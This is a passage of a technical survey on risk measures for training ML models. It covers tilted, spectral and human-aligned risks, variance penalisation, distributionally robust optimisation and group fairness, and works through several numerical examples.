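At t = 1, model B's tenth example gets 94% of the weight, compared with 10% under ERM and 50% under CVaR at α = 0.2. Every example keeps some weight. For a given t, the ratio of two examples' weights depends only on the gap between their losses. At t = 1, a gap of 5 gives a ratio of e⁵, or about 148.

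Like CVaR, the tilted risk has a form with an opponent who reweights the examples. The opponent now has no cap on the weights but pays a fee for moving away from equal ones:

R_t(L) = the maximum over weights q of Σᵢ qᵢLᵢ − (1/t) Σᵢ qᵢ log(nqᵢ)

The last sum is the relative entropy of q from equal weights. It is zero when every weight is 1/n and reaches log n when one example has all the weight. To check the formula, let w be the exponential weights above. Substituting their definition shows that, for any q, the expression to be maximised equals R_t(L) minus 1/t times the relative entropy of q from w. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when q = w, so the maximum is R_t(L). For model B at t = 1, the reweighted mean is 5.214 and the entropy penalty is 1.958, so the maximum is 3.256.

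*Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (Qiu, Lumbreras and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to train quantum circuits on measured energies. *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* (Ben-Tal and Teboulle, 2007) connects OCEs in general to penalties of this kind. Each φ has its own penalty, and for CVaR the penalty is zero up to the cap and infinite beyond it.

The penalty also gives a bound on CVaR. Putting all the weight evenly on the worst fraction α of examples incurs a penalty of (1/t) log(1/α), so CVaR at level α is at most R_t(L) + (1/t) log(1/α). This holds for every α. At α = 0.1 and t = 1, model B's CVaR is 5.5 and the bound is 5.56.

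### Tilted risk as a training objective

*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) proposed choosing the model with the lowest tilted risk on the training sample. They noted that tilted objectives had a long history but little use in machine learning. For a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, they proved that as t rises from zero, the largest loss and the variance of the losses never rise, and the average loss never falls. Unlike CVaR and the largest loss, the tilted objective is differentiable whenever the underlying losses are.

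In their experiments, tilted training took at most about twice as many iterations as ERM. They chose t by trying eight values from 0.1 to 200 and keeping the one that did best on held-out data. This is practical, but it means t did not reflect anyone's prior attitude to large losses. They also defined a two-level version, which computes a tilted risk within each group of examples and then tilts again across the groups, weighting each group by its size.

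For positive t, tilted ERM has the same minimiser as ordinary ERM on the transformed loss exp(tL). The logarithm is increasing, so the model that minimises (1/t) log E[exp(tL)] also minimises E[exp(tL)], which is linear in the loss distribution. If L is cross-entropy and p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class, exp(tL) is 1/pᵗ. Tilted ERM at t = 1 therefore minimises the average of 1/p, which is 100 for an example with p = 0.01 and 2 for one with p = 0.5.

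Someone who prefers to keep averaging and put any caution into the loss can therefore accept tilted ERM. It has the usual drawback of changing the loss, which is that the predicted probabilities can be distorted. With log loss and t = 1, tilted ERM minimises the average of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. If the true probabilities of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2, this average is lowest when the model predicts 0.67 and 0.33. In general, tilting raises the odds to the power 1/(1 + t), which pulls confident predictions towards one half.

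Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that the tilted risks and the mean are the only standard OCEs that satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory for 50–50 mixtures.

The logarithm matters when the objective has other terms, such as a regulariser λ‖θ‖², which discourages large parameters. The gradient of E[exp(tL)] is t exp(tR_t) times the gradient of R_t. For model B at t = 1, that factor is about 26, so leaving out the logarithm would make the same λ about 26 times weaker relative to the data. The factor also shrinks as the losses fall, so the balance between the data and the regulariser would change during training.

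The logarithm also helps with arithmetic. At t = 200, a loss of 5.5 gives exp(1,100), but the largest number that standard double-precision arithmetic can store is about exp(709). Programs avoid this by subtracting the largest loss M first:

R_t(L) = M + (1/t) log E[exp(t(L − M))]

No exponent is then above zero, and nothing overflows.

### Scaling, and more than one threshold

The tilted risk is not coherent, because it fails positive homogeneity. Doubling every loss of model B raises its tilted risk at t = 1 from 3.26 to 8.70 instead of 6.51. This also breaks subadditivity, since doubling a loss is the same as adding it to itself. Changing the units of the loss has the same effect as changing t, so a value of t chosen for cross-entropy in natural logarithms has to change if the loss is in bits.

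OCEs generally share this feature. Ben-Tal and Teboulle place them among the convex risk measures, a wider class that replaces positive homogeneity and subadditivity with convexity. *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management* (2025) reports that an OCE is coherent exactly when its penalty consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. Blier-Wong and colleagues describe the coherent cases as weighted averages of the mean and a single CVaR.

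Whether homogeneity is desirable depends on the application. A bank may reasonably think that a position twice as large is more than twice as risky, because larger positions are harder to sell. But a team that minimises prediction error in metres would probably not want a different model after switching to feet.

An average of two CVaRs at different levels is coherent but not an OCE, because each CVaR needs its own threshold and an OCE has only one η. Blier-Wong and colleagues base an axiom on this difference. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two hospitals gets model A, with a loss of 1.0 everywhere, and which gets model B. Under CVaR at α = 0.2, each hospital's risk before the toss is 2.125, which is higher than the 2.0 average of the two models' risks.

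Suppose the hospitals agree that whoever gets B pays 0.25 to whoever gets A. The loss is then 0.75 on every example with A, and 0.75 on nine examples and 5.75 on the tenth with B. Each hospital's CVaR before the toss falls to 2.0. The payment works because it gives both models the same best threshold, even though the hospital with the riskier model pays the other. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that, under two standard axioms, OCEs are the only risk measures for which a payment that depends on the coin toss can always remove the extra risk. With an average of two CVaRs, the two levels may need different payments, so some extra risk can remain.

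### Weights fixed by rank

Rank-based measures allow any number of thresholds. For a loss that is never negative, the mean is the area under the curve of P(L > r), the probability that the loss exceeds r. A distortion risk passes each probability through a function g before taking the area:

R_g(L) = ∫₀^∞ g(P(L > r)) dr

The function g never decreases, and it satisfies g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. *Coherent distortion risk measures* credits Wang (1996) with introducing measures that use a concave g into insurance mathematics. If g(0.01) = 0.05, an insurer treats a claim with a 1% probability as if its probability were 5%.

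The chance that model B's loss exceeds r is 1 for r below 0.5, and 0.1 for r between 0.5 and 5.5. Its distortion risk is therefore 0.5 + 5 × g(0.1). With g(u) = u this is the mean, 1.0. With g(u) = √u it is 0.5 + 5 × 0.316, or about 2.08.

On a sample, sort the losses from smallest to largest, L₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ L₍ₙ₎, and set L₍₀₎ = 0. For r between L₍ᵢ₋₁₎ and L₍ᵢ₎, the fraction of losses above r is 1 − (i − 1)/n. The area is a sum of rectangles:

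R_g = Σᵢ g(1 − (i − 1)/n) × (L₍ᵢ₎ − L₍ᵢ₋₁₎)

Each loss appears in two neighbouring rectangles, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Collecting the terms gives the weight of the i-th smallest loss:

wᵢ = g(1 − (i − 1)/n) − g(1 − i/n)

With g(u) = √u and ten examples, the largest loss has a weight of 0.316, the second largest 0.131 and the smallest 0.051. These weights depend only on the losses' ranks, so if model B's loss of 5.5 became 5,500, its weight would still be 0.316. Under a tilted risk, its weight would be almost one.

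CVaR is the distortion risk with g(u) = min(u/α, 1). At α = 0.2, g(0.1) = 0.5 and g(0.2) = 1, so the two largest of ten losses each have a weight of 0.5 and the rest have none. Value at risk is also a distortion risk, but its g jumps from 0 to 1 just above α, which puts all the weight on one loss.

Rank-based weights can also describe the coffee drinker who would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum. Let the loss be the number of cups missed out of two. With g(u) = √u, a coin flip between no cups and two has a risk of 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41, while one sure cup has a risk of 1. The weights account for the caution, so utility can be linear in cups of coffee.

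### When a distortion risk is coherent

Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that a weighted average of sorted losses satisfies the four axioms of coherence if and only if the weights are non-negative, add up to one and never fall as losses grow. He named the averages that meet this condition spectral risk measures. Wirch and Hardy (2006), in *Distortion risk measures. Coherence and stochastic dominance*, state the condition in terms of g, which must be concave. The two conditions agree because wᵢ is the rise in g over a step of 1/n, the steps for larger losses lie nearer to u = 0, and a concave function rises fastest there.

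If the weights grow with the losses, pairing the largest weight with the largest loss, and so on down, gives the highest possible total. A spectral risk is therefore the maximum, over all ways of assigning the weights to the examples, of a weighted average of the losses. Each assignment fixes the weights, so the maximum is subadditive for the same reason as CVaR, and it is convex in θ if every loss is.

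Subadditivity fails when larger losses get smaller weights. With the convex function g(u) = u² and two examples, the larger loss has a weight of 0.25 and the smaller one 0.75. One model has losses of 0 and 1, and another has losses of 1 and 0, so each has a risk of 0.25. Their losses sum to 1 on both examples, so the risk of the sum is 1, which is twice the sum of the separate risks.

Acerbi built spectral risks as averages of CVaRs at different levels. On ten examples, the measure with g(u) = √u puts 51% of its weight on the mean, 19% on the largest loss, and 30% on CVaRs at levels in between. Such a mixture suits someone who cares about changes anywhere in the loss distribution, because CVaR at α = 0.05 ignores any change in the lowest 95% of losses. But Acerbi found no purely financial reason to prefer one spectrum to another, and left the choice to each investor's attitude to risk.

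Amarante and Liebrich, in *Distortion Risk Measures*, characterise distortion risks as those that depend only on the loss distribution and are additive for losses that rise and fall together. For instance, if two models' losses rank the examples in the same order, the risk of their summed losses is the sum of their risks. Distortion risks are also positively homogeneous. The only standard OCEs with that property are averages of the mean and one CVaR, so only these averages belong to both families.

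### Weighting losses as people do

Acerbi's condition rules out weights that rise at both ends, but people seem to weigh outcomes this way. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people choose among gambles. In it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and give too much weight to rare extreme outcomes, good and bad, and too little to common ones.

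Leqi, Prasad and Ravikumar (2019), in *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization*, took the weighting of probabilities from this theory and left out the reference point. They define the human risk as E[L w′(F(L))], where F(L) is the fraction of losses no larger than L and w′ is the slope of

w(F) = F + (3 − 3b)/(a² − a + 1) × (F³ − (a + 1)F² + aF)

The parameter a is the point at which w(a) = a, and b sets the curvature, with b = 1 giving the mean. Most of the experiments used a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, which is close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for large losses. The resulting risk measure is a distortion risk with g(u) = 1 − w(1 − u).

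In the motivating example, one model has a loss of 0 with probability 0.95 and 100 with probability 0.05, while another always has a loss of 5.01. ERM selects the first model, whose mean loss is 5. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the weight on the worst 5% rises to 0.11, so the first model's human risk is about 11 and the second model is selected instead. The human risk also separates some models with the same mean and variance, giving a higher score to the one whose rare outcomes are large losses than to the one whose rare outcomes are small losses.

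On ten examples, the largest loss has a weight of 0.20, so model B scores 0.5 + 5 × 0.20, or about 1.50. The smallest loss also has a weight of 0.20, and the two middle losses have only 0.03 each. If a model's loss falls by 0.1 on its easiest example and rises by 0.1 on a middling one, without changing the order of the losses, its mean loss stays the same but its human risk falls. A risk-averse person wouldn't regard this as progress, and the change doesn't lower any spectral risk.

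Leqi and colleagues hoped that avoiding extreme losses would make models fairer to different groups. On synthetic data with a 5% minority, minimising the human risk gave that group a lower loss than ERM did. CVaR with a small α lowered it further but raised the majority's loss more. On a task of predicting gender from face images, minimising the human risk gave an accuracy of 87.5%, against 87.7% for ERM, and the gap between racial groups in how often the model predicted "female" was 0.083 instead of 0.088. That difference is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.02 across ten runs. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* (2019), several reviewers found it unclear why the criterion should improve fairness. Its equal emphasis on the easiest examples gives some reason to share that doubt.

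### The measures side by side

The choice of measure can change which trained model looks best. Leqi, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals*, evaluated five image classifiers with accuracies between 69.0% and 69.8%. ResNet-18 had the lowest average cross-entropy, 1.247 against 1.283 for GoogLeNet. When they added half the variance, GoogLeNet had the lower score, 4.376 against 5.353. GoogLeNet also had lower human risk than ResNet-18 with a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, but higher human risk with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8.

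Their figures labelled CVaR at 0.05 are in the same order as the averages, but they give little information about the tail. Each figure is the average divided by 0.95, which would be the mean of the worst 95% of losses if the best 5% were close to zero.

Model A scores 1.0 on every measure in the table below, so a value above 1.0 for model B means that A has the lower risk under that measure. The values depend on the parameters, so they do not show which measure is the most cautious in general.

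| Family | Formula | Parameter | Coherent? | Convex in θ if each loss is? | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (OCE and spectral) | E[L] | None | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| CVaR (OCE and spectral) | min over η of η + E[(L − η)₊]/α | α = 0.2 | Yes | Yes | 3.00 |
| Mean-variance (OCE, not standard) | E[L] + κVar(L) | κ = 1 | No | Not always | 3.25 |
| Tilted risk (OCE) | (1/t) log E[exp(tL)] | t = 1 | No | Yes | 3.26 |
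| Spectral risk | ∫ g(P(L > r)) dr, g concave | g(u) = √u | Yes | Yes | 2.08 |
| Value at risk (distortion) | Smallest η with P(L > η) ≤ α | α = 0.2 | No | Not always | 0.50 |
| Human risk (distortion) | E[L w′(F(L))] | a = 0.5, b = 0.3 | No | Not always | 1.50 |

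## Variance penalties and worst-case distributions in machine learning, from 2009

Markowitz penalised variance because investors dislike uncertain returns. In learning theory, a variance penalty can help even someone who cares only about the expected loss, because they have to estimate it from a sample and the estimate is more accurate when the loss varies little.

### How variance affects the error of an average

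Take a fixed model whose losses lie between 0 and 1, and let L̄ be its average loss on n random examples. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far L̄ can fall below the expected loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E[L] ≤ L̄ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

This margin is the same for every model. Bennett's inequality has a margin that depends on the variance:

E[L] ≤ L̄ + √(2 Var(L) ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n)

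The square-root term is proportional to the standard deviation. For a model with a constant loss it vanishes, and the rest shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. But nobody can compute this margin without knowing the true variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a version that needs only the sample variance V:

E[L] ≤ L̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

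For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the three margins are:

| Standard deviation of the loss | Hoeffding | Bennett | Maurer and Pontil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The version with the sample variance is looser than Hoeffding's bound for a highly variable loss, but about three times tighter when the standard deviation is 0.05.

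### Sample variance penalisation

With a slightly larger margin, the bound holds for every model in a class at once. Maurer and Pontil proposed choosing the model with the lowest bound, which leads to a method they called sample variance penalisation:

minimise L̄ + λ√(V/n)

Setting λ = 0 gives ERM. For a suitable λ, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the expected loss of the chosen model exceeds that of the best model by at most

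√(32 Var(L\*) ln(3M/δ)/n) + 22 ln(3M/δ)/(n − 1)

Here L\* is the loss of the best model, and M measures the size of the class. If the best model has a constant loss, the first term is zero and the excess shrinks like 1/n, apart from any growth in ln M.

ERM can be slower on the same problem. Maurer and Pontil give an example with two models, one that always has a loss of 0.5 and another that has a loss of 1 with probability 0.5 + ε and 0 otherwise. The second model's expected loss is higher by ε, but ERM picks it whenever its average loss on the sample falls below 0.5.

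Suppose ε = 1/√n. The worse model's sample average has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, so ERM picks that model when the average falls two standard deviations below its mean. This happens about 2% of the time however large n is, so for every sample size there is a problem on which ERM loses 1/√n with that probability. With λ = 2.5, the penalised method picks the worse model only if that model's average falls about 4.5 standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of about three in a million.

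This advantage depends on the better model being the one with the less variable loss. If the variable model has an expected loss of 0.5 − 1/√n instead, it is the better choice, and ERM picks it about 98% of the time, compared with about 31% for the penalised method. Maurer and Pontil acknowledged that their method does worse when better models have more variable losses, but thought this situation somewhat unnatural. It can arise quite easily, though, because a two-class classifier that always predicts probabilities of 0.5 has a constant cross-entropy of 0.69, and most useful classifiers have a lower but more variable one.

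Maurer and Pontil also ran a simulation with 500 models, each with two equally likely losses. They drew each model's mean loss and standard deviation independently, so models with less variable losses were no better on average. With λ = 2.5 and samples of 10 to 500 examples, the penalised method had a consistently lower excess loss than ERM over 10,000 random problems. The gain was small compared with the best models' expected loss of about 0.25.

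### Two defects of the penalty

Like the mean plus one standard deviation, the penalised criterion is not monotone. With a weight of two on the standard deviation, a loss that is 0 or 1 with equal chance scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while a constant loss of 1 scores 1.0, even though it is never the lower of the two.

Like the mean-variance criterion, it need not be convex. For two training examples with losses 1 and θ², it is 1.0 at θ = −1 and θ = 1 but 1.5 at their midpoint, θ = 0.

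In sample variance penalisation, the weight on the standard deviation is λ/√n, which is usually far below two, so the defects are rarer but still possible. With λ = 2.5 and n = 100, a model with a loss of 1 on every example scores 1.0. Cutting one of those losses to zero lowers the mean to 0.99 but raises the sample standard deviation to 0.1, so the score rises to 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 1.015. Maurer and Pontil wrote that perhaps the most pressing problem with their objective was the lack of an efficient way to minimise it.

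Negative weights cause both defects, as they do for the mean-variance criterion. The gradient of the mean plus c standard deviations weights example i by

(1/n) × [1 + c(Lᵢ − mean)/sd]

where sd is the standard deviation. This is negative for any loss more than 1/c standard deviations below the mean.

### The worst average within a ball

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) avoids negative weights by construction. As in the reweighting form of CVaR, an opponent chooses non-negative weights q that add up to one, and the learner minimises the resulting average loss. The opponent has to stay within a ball, which is the set of weights whose distance from equal weights is at most a radius r. A φ-divergence is a common way to measure this distance:

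D(q) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(nqᵢ)

The opponent multiplies example i's weight by nqᵢ, and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The χ² divergence uses φ(s) = ½(s − 1)². Some sources leave out the ½, which changes the meaning of r by a factor of two.

For the χ² ball, the worst average has a simple formula. Write qᵢ = 1/n + uᵢ, where the changes uᵢ add up to zero. Subtracting the mean from every loss then makes no difference to the sum, so

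Σ qᵢLᵢ = mean + Σ uᵢ(Lᵢ − mean)

The condition D(q) ≤ r becomes Σ uᵢ² ≤ 2r/n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most the square root of Σ uᵢ² times the square root of Σ (Lᵢ − mean)², which is n Var(L). Therefore

Σ qᵢLᵢ ≤ mean + √(2r Var(L))

The opponent reaches this limit by making each uᵢ proportional to Lᵢ − mean, which gives

qᵢ = (1/n) × [1 + √(2r)(Lᵢ − mean)/sd]

These are the weights from the gradient of the mean plus c standard deviations, with c = √(2r). The opponent can use them only if none is negative, which means that no loss is more than 1/√(2r) standard deviations below the mean.

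Model B, with nine losses of 0.5 and one of 5.5, has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. At r = 0.5, √(2r) is 1. The weight of the outlier rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × (1 + 4.5/1.5) = 0.4, and each of the others falls to about 0.067. The worst-case average loss is 0.4 × 5.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is the mean plus one standard deviation.

At r = 4.5 the outlier has all the weight, so the worst average is its loss, 5.5. A larger radius doesn't raise it, since no average can exceed the largest loss. The formula with the standard deviation would keep rising, reaching 7.0 at r = 8.

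Once some weights reach zero, a different formula applies. Holland and Tanabe give one that holds for any radius:

worst average = the minimum over η of η + √(1 + 2r) × √(E[(L − η)₊²])

This formula resembles the one for CVaR, but it squares the excess over the threshold and takes a root after averaging. Each example's weight is proportional to its excess over the best η. For model B at r = 0.5, the best η is −0.5, so the excess is 6.0 for the outlier and 1.0 for each of the other nine examples, and the outlier gets 6/(6 + 9) = 0.4 of the weight. Because of the root, the objective is not an average of one term per example, which makes it harder to train on minibatches.

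Unlike the variance penalty, the worst average is monotone, and it is convex in θ if every loss is, because like CVaR it is a maximum of weighted averages with non-negative weights. In the example with a hundred losses, giving the standard deviation a weight of 0.25 corresponds to r = 0.03125. The worst-case distribution then puts no weight on the improved example, so the improved model scores 1.0, the same as the original.

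### Which risk measures are worst cases

Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent risk measure is the worst average over some set of distributions, so each can serve as a DRO objective. Conversely, the worst average over any set of reweightings is coherent. Royset shows why the mean plus c standard deviations is not coherent. It is also a maximum over a set of multipliers on the probabilities, each averaging one, but some take negative values, so the result need not be a probability distribution. The multipliers can all be non-negative only if the risk measure is monotone. Excluding the multipliers that take negative values leaves the χ² ball of radius c²/2.

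Other divergences give other coherent measures. With relative entropy, which uses φ(s) = s log s − s + 1, the worst average is

the minimum over t > 0 of r/t + R_t(L)

where R_t is the tilted risk. For model B at r = 0.5, the best t is about 0.44 and the worst average is about 2.98. The best t changes from model to model, so minimising this is not the same as minimising the tilted risk at a fixed t. If every loss doubles, the best t halves and the worst average doubles. Tilted risk at a fixed t lacks this property because it charges the opponent for divergence instead of limiting it.

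Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also study a version with a penalty on the χ² divergence. If the penalty is 1/(2κ) per unit of divergence, the opponent's best total after the penalty is the mean plus κ times the variance, as long as the weights that give this value are all non-negative. For model B this holds up to κ = 1, where the value is 3.25. At κ = 2 the mean-variance criterion gives 5.5 by using negative weights on nine examples, but the opponent can reach only 4.375 with non-negative weights.

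This objective is an optimised certainty equivalent. Its penalty is x + κx², except that it is flat below x = −1/(2κ), where x + κx² would rise again as x decreases. Holland and Tanabe point out that a more obvious repair, penalising only upward deviations with x + (x)₊²/2, gives back the plain mean, because the learner can raise η until no loss exceeds it.

For small balls, the choice of divergence hardly matters. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains that most φ-divergences resemble χ² near equal weights, so a small ball of almost any kind acts like a variance penalty. For model B at r = 0.005, the worst average is 1.150 with χ² and 1.156 with relative entropy. CVaR is an exception because its φ is flat below the cap and so has no curvature near equal weights.

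### A radius that shrinks with the sample

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, used the χ² ball to make Maurer and Pontil's idea computable. They set the radius to ρ/n, so that the worst average on the sample is approximately

L̄ + √(2ρV/n)

This is sample variance penalisation with λ = √(2ρ). For losses with a range of width W, they proved that the worst average never exceeds the penalised average and is at most 2Wρ/n below it. This gap shrinks faster than the penalty, which is of order 1/√n. When the variance is large enough relative to W²/n, the worst average and the penalised average are equal with high probability. Training on the worst average is therefore a convex substitute for variance penalisation whenever the loss is convex.

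They also showed that, with high probability, the learned model's true expected loss exceeds its worst average on the sample by at most a constant times ρ/n. The learner therefore minimises an upper estimate of the expected loss on new data, up to this small correction. For a model with d parameters, the guarantee needs ρ to be roughly d log n. If there are more parameters than examples, as in many neural networks, ρ/n is then above one and the guarantee gives little information.

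Their example of a faster rate is a contrived problem of estimating a median. The data are −1, 0 or 1, where 0 has probability 1/√n and the other two values are equally likely. The loss of a guess θ is |θ − x| − |x|. The best guess is 0, whose loss is always zero. ERM chooses 1 or −1 whenever more than half of the sample takes that value. For n of at least 20, its excess risk is at least 1/√n with probability at least 8.8%. The DRO solution has an excess risk of at most 45 log n/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n. That bound falls below 1/√n only when n is above about 330,000, although the method may do better than its bound.

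Duchi and Namkoong also simulated a problem with 50 parameters, in which the loss was a quadratic plus noise. With 100 examples, the excess loss of the DRO solution was less than a fifth of ERM's. They acknowledged that the setting favoured their method, since the parameters that minimised the expected loss also minimised the variance. In classification experiments, DRO improved performance on rare classes and slightly worsened it on common ones.

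The method cannot beat ERM everywhere, since least squares is essentially optimal for linear regression with normally distributed noise. In smooth problems with large samples, Duchi and Namkoong found that the DRO solution has the same variance as the ERM solution but also has a bias, which grows with ρ and with how fast the standard deviation of the loss changes near the best parameters. This bias is zero in the linear regression case.

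### Sampling error or a changed distribution

The goal of Duchi and Namkoong's method is still a low expected loss on the distribution that produced the training data. The ball is needed only because the sample represents that distribution imperfectly, and it shrinks as the sample grows. With ρ = 3 and 10,000 examples, r is 0.0003 and the penalty is about 0.024 standard deviations of the loss. With a million examples the penalty is a tenth of that, and in the limit the objective becomes the mean loss.

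Other learners expect the model to face different data after training. More training examples do not remove this concern, so these learners keep r fixed as n grows. At r = 0.5 the penalty is one standard deviation for any n, provided that no weight reaches zero, and the model that minimises the penalised loss may differ from the ERM solution even with unlimited data. Levy and colleagues motivate this kind of DRO by performance across subpopulations and uncertainty about the test distribution. They note that an earlier training method worked well for radii of about 1/n, but was slower than using the full data at every step when r was around one or more.

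A fixed radius r determines which groups the objective covers. If a group makes up a fraction p of the data and the test data contain only that group, its examples have 1/p times their normal weight and all others have none, so the χ² divergence is ½(1/p − 1). A ball of radius r therefore contains every group with a share of at least 1/(1 + 2r), which is half the data at r = 0.5 and a tenth at r = 4.5. The worst-case average loss over the ball is an upper bound on the average loss of every such group, and the learner does not need to know which groups exist.

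How to judge the trained model also depends on the purpose of the ball. If the ball is meant to reduce sampling error, DRO should lower the average loss on new data from the same source. If it is meant to prepare for a changed distribution, that average may well rise, and the model should be tested on data from the changed distribution or from the groups of interest. An improvement on ordinary test data is not evidence that a model will cope with a shift.

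A divergence ball may also describe real shifts poorly. Like CVaR, it only reweights existing examples, whereas adversarial training, which Royset describes as another form of DRO, alters the examples themselves. The ball also contains reweightings that no real change would produce, because it allows extra weight on the examples with the largest losses even if they have nothing else in common. Levy and colleagues cite several proposals for constraints that rule out some of these reweightings.

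## Minority groups and wrong labels among the worst losses, from 2018

A model's developers may not know who belongs to the small groups on which it performs poorly, and Royset points out that law or company policy sometimes forbids using sensitive characteristics in training. Training on conditional value at risk (CVaR) protects such groups without identifying them, as long as they are large enough. But the examples with the largest losses may have wrong or unpredictable labels, and giving them more weight can make the model worse.

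### A bound for every large enough group

Suppose a group makes up a fraction p of the n training examples, and p is at least α. The group's average loss is a weighted average over all the examples, with weight 1/(pn) on each member and zero on everyone else. These weights add up to one, and none of them exceeds 1/(αn). They are therefore among the weights that the opponent may choose in the reweighting form of CVaR, and the opponent's maximum is at least as large:

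average loss of the group = (1/(pn)) Σ Lᵢ over its members ≤ CVaR(L)

As with the χ² ball, the bound depends only on the group's size, so it covers overlapping groups and groups nobody has thought of. The argument also works for the whole population, with probabilities in place of weights.

If αn is a whole number, the αn examples with the largest losses form a group whose average loss is exactly the CVaR, so no smaller number can bound the average loss of every group of that size. A χ² ball that contains all these groups gives a looser bound. For model B, with nine losses of 0.5 and one of 5.5, the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 3.0, but the worst average over a χ² ball of radius 2 is 4.0.

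Most groups have an average loss well below the bound. Any pair of model B's examples that excludes the tenth has an average loss of 0.5, and lowering the CVaR from 3.0 to 2.5 would not help such a pair.

### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that retrain on data from their own users. People who get poor predictions tend to leave, so the next training set contains fewer people like them and the next model serves them worse. In their model of this process, a group with N users and average loss R has

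N × ν(R) + b

users in the next round, where ν(R) is the fraction who stay and b is the number who join.

In one example, two groups have true values of −1 and 1, and the model predicts a single number for everyone. The loss is squared error, and a fraction e^(−R) of each group's users stays, where R is the group's average loss. If the groups are the same size, ERM predicts 0, so each group has a loss of 1 and keeps 37% of its users.

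Now suppose that by chance the second group has 55% of the users. ERM predicts 0.1, so the smaller group has a loss of 1.21 and keeps 30% of its users, while the larger has a loss of 0.81 and keeps 44%. If equal numbers of new users join each group, at the rate that would keep two equal groups at a constant size, the larger group's share rises to 55.5% in the next round and eventually approaches 100%. For any α up to 0.45, the CVaR is the larger of the two groups' losses, so minimising it would give a prediction of 0. Both groups would then keep the same fraction of their users, and their sizes would even out again.

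Hashimoto and colleagues trained on the worst average loss over a χ² ball, which did better in their tests than balls based on other divergences. If the smallest group has a share of at least s, they set the radius to (1/s − 1)², using a χ² divergence without the factor of ½. This is larger than necessary, since a radius of 1/s − 1 is enough. For s = 0.2, their radius is 16 instead of 4, and the ball covers groups as small as 6% of the data.

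They simulated two groups of 1,000 users each and trained a linear classifier. A single classifier could serve both groups well, but the best classifier for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. Under ERM, in most runs, one group shrank and lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds. With the χ² objective, accuracy stayed at about 80%, and was 75% even for a group that made up 1% of the data.

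Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocompletion, using 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained five models with each method, varying the share of African-American English from 10% to 90%. Each of 1,000 paid participants retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with help from one of the models, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate repeated training. The χ² objective raised the median satisfaction of the minority group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with slightly lower figures for the majority.

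These results only partly support the argument about retraining. The participants were not necessarily speakers of the dialect they typed, and nobody observed real users leaving over time. Participants' comments suggested that they valued completions of slang more than those of common words, so some of the gain may come from a mismatch between the loss and what people wanted. Hashimoto and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the groups with high losses may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

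### Risk measures across known groups

When developers do know the groups, they can apply a risk measure to the groups' average losses. Williamson and Menon (2019) proposed this in *Fairness risk measures* and listed seven axioms for such a measure. Four are the axioms of coherence, with convexity in place of subadditivity, and another is a continuity condition. The other two require the measure to depend only on the distribution of group losses and to exceed the mean whenever those losses differ. Williamson and Menon argued for convexity partly because, without it, dividing people into finer groups could lower the measured risk.

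CVaR with α below 1 satisfies all seven axioms. Suppose four groups have average losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.1 and count equally. The mean is 0.5, CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.75, and CVaR at α = 0.25 is 1.1, the loss of the worst group. Williamson and Menon connect minimising the worst group's loss to John Rawls's maximin principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group, and minimising the mean to John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who favours the best average.

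Williamson and Menon tested the idea on synthetic data and on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. Over 100 random splits of the data, more risk-averse settings narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified high earners, but also lowered accuracy. Williamson and Menon called the trade-off reasonable.

Later work extended the scheme. Vitt, Dentcheva and Xiong (2018), in *Risk–Averse Classification*, had already allowed a different risk measure for each class of answer. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, measure risk within each group, then across the groups in each class, and finally across classes. For two groups with shares p₁ and p₂ and risks ρ₁ and ρ₂, the middle step can use

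p₁ρ₁ + p₂ρ₂ + κ p₁p₂ |ρ₁ − ρ₂|

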